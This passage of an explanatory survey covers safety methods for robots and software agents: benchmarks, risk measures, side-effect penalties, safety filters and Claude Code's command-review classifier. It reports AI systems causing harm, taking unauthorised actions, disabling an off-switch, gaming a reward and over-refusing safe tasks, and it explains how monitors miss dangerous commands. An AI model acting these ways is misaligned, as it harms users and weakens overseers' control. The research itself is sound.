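Models also wrote most of the rules. A model looks at an ordinary photograph taken by a robot or a person doing chores and proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child. An image generator then edits the photograph to match. The model writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, then writes rules that forbid the bad ones. One such rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A further process looks for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule.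 For example, Asimov's ban on injuring a human would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version tells the robot to minimise harm.

To test the rules, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark from edited photographs, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. It measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed 83.6% of the time with no constitution, 85.1% with Asimov's three laws and 87.7% with the best generated constitution. In a second test, the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. The model scored 80.9% with the generated constitution and 33.6% without one. The best overall score the team reports, 84.3%, is the average of 87.7% and 80.9%. Detailed rules therefore helped a great deal when the prompt had corrupted the model's judgement, but only a little otherwise.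 Even that small gain is uncertain, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question.

The best constitution has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. A robot would need extra time to process it before acting, and few hospital managers would read it closely. A model also still needs common sense to apply a long constitution. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution required it to protect fragile items.

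A rule also has no effect if the model fails to recognize that it applies. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on a new version of the benchmark. The best three identified the likely type of injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. On videos, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 percentage points lower than on text, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower.

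Planning a whole task safely is harder for a model than judging whether one action is safe, even when it has a perfect description of the scene. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave models written descriptions of kitchens with about 12 hazards each. To heat a slice of potato, for instance, the agent might have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, avoid a metal plate and an expired potato, and switch everything off at the end. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe single actions, but it also rejected 22.7% of safe ones. It completed 78% of whole tasks safely, and the other eight models, none of them current, each completed less than 65% safely.

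Better planning does not by itself close this gap. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) covers 23 models and 12,279 tasks. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for 0.4% of the tasks, but 28.3% of its plans were dangerous. Among 18 open models of very different sizes, planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the ability to avoid danger ranged only from 38% to 57%.

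Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested current models by letting them control a simulated robot arm. In one scene, the instruction is "close the microwave" and a cat is in the path of the door. None of the 91 hazardous scenes has a safe way to finish the task, so the model should refuse. Chang and colleagues also showed each model the same scenes and instructions without giving it control, and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. These are the results for six of the twelve models:

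| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when in control | Caused harm when in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

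In the remaining trials, the robot neither refused because of the danger nor caused harm, mostly because it failed at the task. Task failure also explains why Qwen3-VL-235B, which failed in 93.8% of trials, caused harm in only 2.9%.

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the question itself draws attention to risk and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Even so, the gap between that column and the others is large. In 48.7% of the harmful trials across all twelve models, the model's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In about two thirds of its harmful trials, Claude Fable 5.2 instead noticed a danger and tried to work around it, for example by putting medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby". Asking models to reason in writing before acting made almost no difference. Reminding them that the people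 and animals were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

These figures come from a severe test in which the instructions did not mention safety and models with adjustable reasoning used a low setting. The simulator also counts a dangerous arrangement as harm, such as a medicine bottle within a baby's reach, even if nobody has swallowed anything. But a household robot will get plenty of ordinary requests that do not mention safety. The models did worst when the danger was visible only in the image, causing harm in 49.7% of trials, compared with 25.2% when the danger was clear from the words alone.

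Models are also often too cautious about safe tasks. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on generated images of robots at work. The models had to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, or proceed with precautions. For sequences of images, they could also choose to recover from a failure themselves or call a human. To get credit, a model had to choose the right response, identify any risk, and propose a workable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 did all this for 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of sequences, and GPT-6 Astra for 55.8% and 57.2%. When a single image showed a safe task, Claude Opus 5.5 chose something other than proceeding 49.2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 41.7%. When the task called for refusal, a question or precautions, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly chose to proceed only 4.6% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 6.5%.

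Errors in the answer key explain only a small part of these low scores, because a separate panel of experts agreed with the key's choice of response in more than 90% of a sample. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model that rejects many safe tasks when asked about a picture and carries out many dangerous ones when controlling the arm does not represent the hazard reliably.

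Developers are beginning to test for this themselves. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The company's robot models are designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* (Google DeepMind) describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot that works near people still needs the independent layers of protection that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

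Designers can combine the four representations. Nakamura and colleagues labelled their images of spills by hand, but they suggest that a model trained on both images and text could label them instead. A sentence such as "do not spill anything" could then define the failure set, and engineers could use reachability analysis to find the states from which a spill is unavoidable. The model's labelling mistakes would carry over into the boundary, but engineers could look for them before the robot started work.

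| Representation | What the agent stores | How the agent uses it | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Facts, the effects of actions, and rules or arguments | Checks each planned step against the rules, or weighs the arguments for each option | Hazards nobody has written a rule for; exact degrees of risk |
| Unsafe set | A boundary computed from a model of how the state changes | Stays on the safe side, or switches to the safest action near the boundary | Hazards with no usable formula; systems with too many quantities to compute |
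| Learned representation | A world model, a failure detector and an estimate of V, all learned from data | Predicts the result of an action and steps in if failure may become unavoidable | Failures unlike those in the training data; a formal guarantee |
| Plain language | Written rules, plus whatever the language model learned in training | Reads the rules and the scene, then judges an action or writes a plan | A precise boundary; any assurance that the model will apply a rule while acting |

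## How does an agent choose cautiously when it is unsure what is dangerous?

An agent can represent a hazard well and still not know whether its next action will lead to it. Suppose the infusion agent's patient is in severe pain and breathing 11 times a minute. A higher dose would probably relieve the pain, but it might stop the patient's breathing. The agent could use any of several decision rules to choose a dose under this uncertainty, and the rules lead to different doses.

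### Four rules for a single decision

Suppose the designers have scored the results of each of the agent's actions other than calling a nurse. If all goes well, raising the dose scores +10, holding it +4 and lowering it +1. If the patient's breathing fails, the score is −500 instead. The agent estimates the probability of breathing failure as 0.01 if it raises the dose, 0.001 if it holds it and zero if it lowers it.

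The *expected value* of an action is its average score, with each possible score x weighted by its probability p:

E[X] = Σ p·x

Raising the dose has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. Holding it is worth about 3.5 and lowering it 1, so an agent that maximises expected value raises the dose. This choice depends heavily on the figure of −500. If it were −700, raising would be worth 2.9 and holding 3.3, so the agent would hold. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a driverless car does not crash on average. Designers can make the agent more careful by changing the scores, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily turns into "cost function hacking".

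A *chance constraint* puts a limit δ on the probability of harm, and the agent picks the best action within the limit:

maximise E[X] subject to P(harm) ≤ δ

Charnes and Cooper (1959) developed chance constraints for industrial planning in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. With a 0.5% limit on the risk of harm, the infusion agent may not raise the dose, so it holds. Nobody has to decide how many points a death is worth. But the limit is the same however bad the harm is, so the agent would hold even if the 0.1% risk from holding were of killing everyone on the ward. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but unsuitable where some harms are much worse than others.

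*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes. The designers choose a share α, such as 5%, and the agent compares its actions only on the worst 5% of cases:

CVaR(X) = average of X over the worst α of cases

If the agent raises the dose, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% in which breathing fails and another 4% in which all goes well, so the average is (0.01 × −500 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92. The same calculation gives about −6.1 for holding the dose and 1 for lowering it, so the agent lowers it. With α at 20%, holding would have the highest score, about 1.5, so the agent would hold the dose. With α at 100%, CVaR is the same as expected value. The designers must choose α according to how cautious they want the agent to be, because patient data cannot determine it.

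Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate CVaR without first working out which cases are the worst. Written for losses L, where a score of −500 is a loss of 500, it is the smallest value that this expression can take for any number c:

c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / α

For raising the dose, the best c is −10, which gives −10 + (0.01 × 510) / 0.05 = 92, the earlier result with its sign reversed. A computer can apply the formula to a large sample of simulated cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote the formula for investors. According to Majumdar and Pavone, international banking guidelines adopted CVaR for market risk in 2014.

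The *worst-case* rule ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst possible result is the least bad:

maxₐ min X(a)

Raising and holding the dose can both end at −500, so the agent lowers it. The rule rates raising and holding as equally bad, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other. If lowering the dose also had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending at −500, the rule would rate all three options as equally bad. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, a car with the goal of never crashing "would never leave the garage".

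| Action | Expected value | Probability of harm | Average of worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 4.9 | 1% | −92 | −500 |
| Hold | 3.5 | 0.1% | −6.1 | −500 |
| Lower | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| The agent's choice | Raise | Hold (limit of 0.5%) | Lower | Lower |

Majumdar and Pavone propose six conditions for any sensible measure of risk. One is that if a robot's outcome is worse than another's in every scenario, the first robot must not count as less risky. Expected value, CVaR and the worst case all meet these conditions, so the conditions alone do not determine which measure a hospital should use.

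### From one dose to a whole night

The infusion agent makes 288 decisions a day. If it held the dose every time, and each decision carried an independent 0.1% risk of harm, the risk over the day would be 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 25%, even though each decision is within the 0.5% limit. The designers therefore need a limit that covers the whole sequence.

A *constrained Markov decision process* provides one. It adds a running total for cost to the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

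maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the budget. On the ward, the reward could be points for comfort, the cost could be the number of minutes in which the patient is not breathing enough, and the budget could be one minute a night.

Most training methods handle the budget by putting a price λ on cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent then maximises

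J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and the training program adjusts the price as it goes along:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

η sets how fast the penalty λ changes. Suppose λ is 2 points per minute of poor breathing, η is 0.5, and the current policy averages four minutes a night, three over the one-minute budget. λ then rises to 3.5. A dose increase that brings 3 points of comfort and one expected minute of poor breathing used to gain a point overall, but now it loses half a point. If the average later drops below a minute, λ falls and the agent accepts more risk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent usually learns two separate predictions, one of future reward and one of future cost (here, minutes of poor breathing).

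Under this rule, the Lagrange multiplier rises only after a policy has broken the limit, which is a good reason to train in a simulator. It keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the limit, even when the violation is already shrinking fast, so it ends up too high and then falls too far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings by making the multiplier also depend on the size of the current violation and how quickly it is changing.

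### Why a limit on average harm can permit a disaster

A budget of one minute of poor breathing a night limits only the average, so an agent can meet it with 199 perfect nights and one night on which the patient breathes poorly for 200 minutes. *SteinGate* (2026) describes the general problem that a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how far this happens by testing five standard training methods on three simulated tasks in which a robot moves among many hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per run. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average over all runs. On one task, a method met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Its reward was only 2.9, compared with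 about 25 for the best methods.

One remedy is to limit CVaR, the average cost of the worst runs, instead of the average cost of all runs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out this approach formally. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, two of them based on the worst runs. On the navigation task where they compared all four, tightening the constraints drove the reward towards zero, which meant the robot had stopped doing its job, but it was still unsafe, with an average cost above about 130 in the worst tenth of runs.

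Results were much better on simulated running robots with a speed limit. One method kept the worst tenth of runs within budget in every training run on three of four tasks, while still earning high rewards. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control of the worst runs depends on whether a policy can often be both safe and successful. Nearly all runs on the running tasks were both, while on one navigation task only 7% were. The explanation is plausible, but every success was on a running task and every failure on a navigation task, so another difference between the tasks could be responsible. If the explanation is right, a stricter limit on the infusion agent won't produce a safe and effective dose for patients who have none.

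### Penalties for side effects

Every rule so far needs somebody to have named the harm. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room may think of forbidding it to hit people and forget about the vase. *Side-effect penalties* are meant for whatever the designer forgot. The agent loses points for changing the world more than its task requires:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, s′)

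Here s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and d measures the difference between s and s′.

*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measures how many possibilities the agent has destroyed:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0)

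The sum covers all N possible states y. R(s, y) measures how easily the agent can get from s to y, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a room has ten possible states, and the vase is intact in five of them. Breaking the vase puts those five out of reach, so d is 0.5. If λ is 10, the agent loses 5 points for breaking the vase, so it will walk around it if the detour loses it only 1 point. The same penalty would not stop it from breaking eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points.

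Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties in tiny grid worlds and found that the choice of baseline mattered a great deal. In one world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change. In another world, the agent earned points for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the vase broke in that baseline, so some versions of the agent rescued it, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. Both problems disappeared when the baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

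*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and the agent loses points for changing how well it could pursue them:

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for extra goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could earn 6 points for one extra goal and 4 for another. If pushing a crate into a corner cuts the 6 to 1 and leaves the 4 unchanged, the change is 5 out of 10, and the penalty is half of λ. The penalty applies even if the agent does not know that crates in corners are bad, as long as a stuck crate would hinder some of its extra goals.

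Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested this in five grid worlds in *Conservative Agency*. An ordinary agent failed three of the tests: it pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The agent with the new penalty passed all five, although its extra goals were random and nobody had told it what counted as a side effect. In one experiment on how many extra goals the agent needed, five were enough. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it counts only lost possibilities, and an agent that disables its off-switch gains some. However, the successful agent had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without a model disabled the switch.

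Results were weaker in larger worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a game with billions of possible states, in which patterns of living cells grow and die. An agent with a single extra goal caused 28% as many side effects as an ordinary agent on one task, but about three quarters as many on another. On the task with the most random change, it caused 39% as many side effects and earned 11% more reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) replaces the penalty with a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, and its design gives the agent no reason to interfere with events like the sushi being eaten.

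*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 2,211 runs in which agents using 11 language models handled email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent took an action nobody had authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. When the request was ambiguous, this happened in 38.8% of runs. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

Researchers have begun to adapt the penalties to such agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do one another favours, some of which can harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) still considers reversibility but does not use a penalty. Each tool comes with a record of whether and how its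 effects can be undone, and an ordinary program uses that record to classify each proposed use. This is much easier to check than a learned penalty, but people still have to make sure the records are correct. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep a penalty and raise its weight after each bad outcome, which controls the long-run rate of harm but cannot prevent the first bad outcome.

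### Caution has victims too

If the infusion agent lowers the dose for 1,000 patients like this one, none stop breathing but all stay in pain. If it keeps the dose the same, about one stops breathing and the rest get some relief. If it raises the dose, about ten stop breathing. An agent that always lowers the dose looks safe only if pain isn't counted as a harm.

Drug trials have the same conflict between patients, because caution that protects people in the trial can make it harder to find the right dose for those who take the drug later. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026), an agent assigns doses to simulated patients to find the highest dose that people can tolerate. When trained with a small penalty for toxic reactions, it picked the right dose in 56% of trials and stopped 3.5% of trials needlessly. Without the penalty, it picked the right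 dose in about 60% of trials and stopped fewer than 1% needlessly, but the fraction of patients classed as unsafe rose from 18% to between 32% and 36%.

If the penalty is too strong, the agent does nothing. In the grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the run. This put every extra goal out of reach, so the agent received the full penalty of λ. With λ above 1, the agent never went to the goal. In the game of living cells, a large enough penalty made the agent stop moving. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap", in which an agent trained on penalties alone, with no reward for finishing the task, never succeeded.

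Written instructions can have a similar effect. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tests how often misleading signs of danger make language-model agents hold back when they should act. Instructing Gemini 3 Flash, an older model, to put caution first raised the rate from 9.8% to 86.3% of 51 cases. A smaller test, using seven cases that involved a legal duty to preserve records, suggests that such caution can depend more on wording than on danger. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven when the text contained an explicit warning, but in none when the text only stated the facts.

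Defenders of caution can reply that these are faults of tuning, and that death is permanent while an hour of pain is not. Permanence justifies a much larger penalty for death, but pain should still carry a penalty. Suppose the designers count hours of severe pain and change the score for lowering the dose from +1 to −20. An agent using CVaR now holds the dose, because the average of the worst 5% of outcomes for holding is still −6.1, which is better than −20. An agent using the worst-case rule still lowers it, because −20 is better than −500. CVaR can therefore take both harms into account, while an agent using the worst-case rule will accept any certain pain that scores better than death to avoid even the smallest chance of death.

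λ is also hard to tune. Designers often start with a high value and reduce it until the agent becomes useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the range of good values can be very narrow, so a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Side-effect penalties compare the agent's action with a baseline, usually inaction. This works well for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed an odd consequence of this for a car carrying coffee on a winding road. If the car would crash without the agent's next action, the coffee would spill in the baseline too, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

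If the infusion agent does nothing, the pump keeps running. Suppose the patient's breathing is failing and stopping the pump would save them. The patient dies in the baseline, so saving them counts as a very large change. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses, so it penalises the rescue if the extra goals depend on the patient's condition. Relative reachability would not penalise the rescue because it counts only losses, but this is also why it failed the off-switch test.

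Designers can respond by choosing a better baseline. For a machine with one narrow job, experts may be able to write a safe default by hand, such as "stop the pump and call a nurse". Lindner and colleagues accept this approach but note that it takes time and is not always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. Even a good baseline does not separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In their chemical plant example, an agent penalized for each kilogram of waste may choose a process that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Someone still has to specify that poison is worse, and the penalty was meant to avoid that kind of work.

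### Hazards the agent considers impossible

The patient discussed earlier takes 12 shallow breaths a minute after an evening sedative. If the agent's model assigns breathing failure a probability of zero at that rate, raising the dose scores +10 for certain. Its expected value, the average of its worst 5% of outcomes and its worst case are all +10, and its probability of harm is within any limit, so the agent would raise the dose under all four rules.

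One reply is that the agent should never have been so sure, because even a few hundred patients treated without harm cannot rule out a rare danger. Majumdar and Pavone describe *distributional robustness*, in which the agent considers a set of probabilities that fit what it knows and plans for the worst of them. If that set includes a 1% risk of breathing failure, the figures in the table apply again, and a limit of 0.5% rules out the increase. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, so the agent becomes less cautious as it gathers evidence. Pessimistic agents that can ask a human mentor what to do also start from a set of possible models.

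An agent can also learn about disasters from near misses. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates very rare losses from less extreme ones. A hospital that has never had a death from its pumps may have hundreds of records of patients whose breathing became dangerously slow, and these could be used to estimate the risk of a death. The estimate is reliable only if deaths follow the same pattern as the near misses, and there is no near miss to learn from when a patient breathes at a normal rate until breathing stops.

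These methods help when the agent's model includes the hazard but underestimates it. If the model cannot represent shallow breathing, no set of probabilities over its states will include the danger. A side-effect penalty can apply even if the agent has not identified the hazard, but only if the agent predicts that its action will change something. An agent that expects the patient to keep breathing either way predicts no difference between raising the dose and doing nothing, so it incurs no penalty.

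## What can stop a dangerous action just before it happens?

An infusion agent whose model wrongly rules out a danger will raise the dose under any of the decision rules just described. A safety filter between the agent and the pump may still catch the mistake. A filter is worth having only if engineers can trust it more than they trust the agent, so they usually make it much simpler than the agent.

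Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with the task of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct, and a slow, simple one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A checker then reads the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list always comes out sorted, however many bugs the fast program has, because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Sha wants the same protection for painkiller pumps that patients control with a button, which must be safe even though nobody can verify what the patient will do.

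This kind of filter does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the filter again each time they retrain the agent, and that verifying it gets no harder as the agent grows more complex. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the agent itself.

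### Simplex: switching to a backup

In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally runs the system, a simple controller serves as a backup, and a monitor selects which one to use. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, while its second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been flying for over 25 years. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

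The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the backup can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. This is a stricter condition than being outside the unsafe set, because the backup may fail in a state where the best possible action would keep the system safe.

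Suppose the infusion agent's backup is to stop the pump and call a nurse, and the patient must never take fewer than 8 breaths a minute. After the pump stops, the drug already in the blood may lower the rate by another 2 breaths, so the backup works only if the rate is at least 10 when the pump stops. The monitor checks every five minutes, and the largest dose the pump can give in that time may lower the rate by 1 more. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup whenever a check shows a rate below 11.

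For faster systems, the monitor can predict the state each proposed action would lead to and check whether the backup could recover from there. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Engineers can compute the boundary of the recoverable states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state each time. Hobbs and colleagues recommend simulation for complicated systems, where nobody can compute the whole boundary, but predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

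The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the patient's rate returns to 11, the agent may immediately lower the rate again, and control will keep switching between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before control returns to the agent. On a ward, the designers could require a nurse to examine the patient before the agent resumes.

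### Shields: removing unsafe choices

Simplex requires somebody to design a backup. With a *shield*, engineers write down what must never happen and a rough model of the surroundings, and a computer works out which actions are safe in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, demonstrate this with a learning agent that controls the valve of a hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To reduce wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, and closed for at least three once closed. The engineers write these rules in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. The rule against overflowing, for instance, is

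G(level < 100)

where G means "always". The model says only that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and that 0 to 1 litres a second flow out.

The computer treats the problem as a game. Each second, the surroundings set the flows within the limits of the model, and the agent sets the valve. The agent loses if it breaks a rule. The computer finds every state from which the surroundings could force a loss, and the shield forbids any action that might lead to such a state. In this game of 602 states, the shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93, a limit that the computer worked out and nobody wrote into the rules. From 93, three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow bring the level to 99, but from 94 they would bring it to 100.

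A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterward and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works even for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. During training, the engineers can penalize the agent for each choice the shield replaces, or let it collect the reward without a penalty. In both cases the trained agent may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on.

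The guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as the model allows. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it when the tank holds 93 litres adds 9 litres and the tank overflows. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only in surroundings that match the model.

### Control barrier functions: slowing down near the edge

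Switching to a backup can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues mention a car that intervenes only by braking as hard as it can, which is unpleasant for passengers and wears out the brakes. A *control barrier function* makes smaller corrections earlier. Engineers define a safety margin h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and limit how fast it may shrink. In its simplest form, the condition that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out is

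dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a number the engineers choose. If α is 0.5 per second, a robot with 10 metres to spare may approach a wall at up to 5 metres per second. With 4 metres to spare the limit is 2 metres per second, and with 1 metre it is half a metre per second, so the robot can come close to the wall but never reach it. An older condition did not let the margin shrink at all, which would stop the robot from approaching the wall even from the far side of a hall.

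If the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter picks the nearest action that satisfies it:

minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_policy is the proposed action and u is the one the robot carries out. At 10 metres, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 8 metres per second to 5 and leaves a proposed speed of 3 unchanged. If the robot is moving diagonally, the filter reduces only its speed towards the wall. If a gust or a sensor error has put the robot over the boundary, the condition requires it to back away, at half a metre per second or more when h is −1 metre.

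This example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real robot has to brake, and to stay within the falling speed limit it must decelerate each second by half its current speed. At 5 metres per second, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second each second. If its brakes can manage at most 5 metres per second each second, it cannot obey the rule above 10 metres per second. The engineers then have to include the stopping distance in h, which is the boundary calculation described earlier for the car and the lorry.

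### A robot with a verified guard

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) presents a filter for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot navigates with standard software that nobody has verified. A separate safety program reads the robot's laser scanner, and its only rule is to request a stop if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A third program normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels unchanged, but replaces them all with zero when the safety program requests a stop.

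The team used a model checker, which tries every possible run of a program, to confirm that whenever the safety program records that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. The team also wrote a simplified version of the program that forwards commands and proved that this version sends only zero speeds after a stop request. In a simulated waste store, the guard stopped the robot so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot farther from obstacles. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time.

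The proofs don't show that the robot stops in time. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker could not handle exact times, so a robot that stopped after hitting a barrel would satisfy the property. At half a metre per second, the robot travels 5 centimetres for every tenth of a second of delay. As soon as the safety program sends the stop command, it also adds the belief that the robot has stopped, whether or not the wheels have. The evidence that the robot stops in time comes from the laboratory tests. In this prototype, the guard and the navigation software share a scanner and a computer, so a fault in the scanner or computer could disable both, though Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate them in a final version. They also warn that stopping is not always safe, for example beside something dangerous.

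### Filters for agents that run commands

A software agent has no physical measure of danger such as distance to a wall, and whether a command is dangerous often depends on what the user wanted. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It used to ask permission before most commands. In *auto mode*, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews them instead. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for several plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

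An ordinary program first checks a command against fixed rules. These let harmless actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. Users and companies can also write rules that forbid an action, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that these rules apply even when the user has turned off the other checks.

Most of the remaining commands go to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hides the results of earlier commands. It also hides the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve a bad command. The classifier has more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion, switching off logs, and changing shared resources that the agent did not create. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up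 old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent prepared to delete them from a shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The review has two stages. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons at length about anything that check flagged. In a test of an early version on 10,000 real commands, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the share that got through rose from 6.6% with the quick check alone to 17% with the full process. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

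Anthropic designed the classifier to block some actions even if the user agrees to them, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This *hard denial* is weaker than a fixed rule because the classifier may fail to recognise what the command does.

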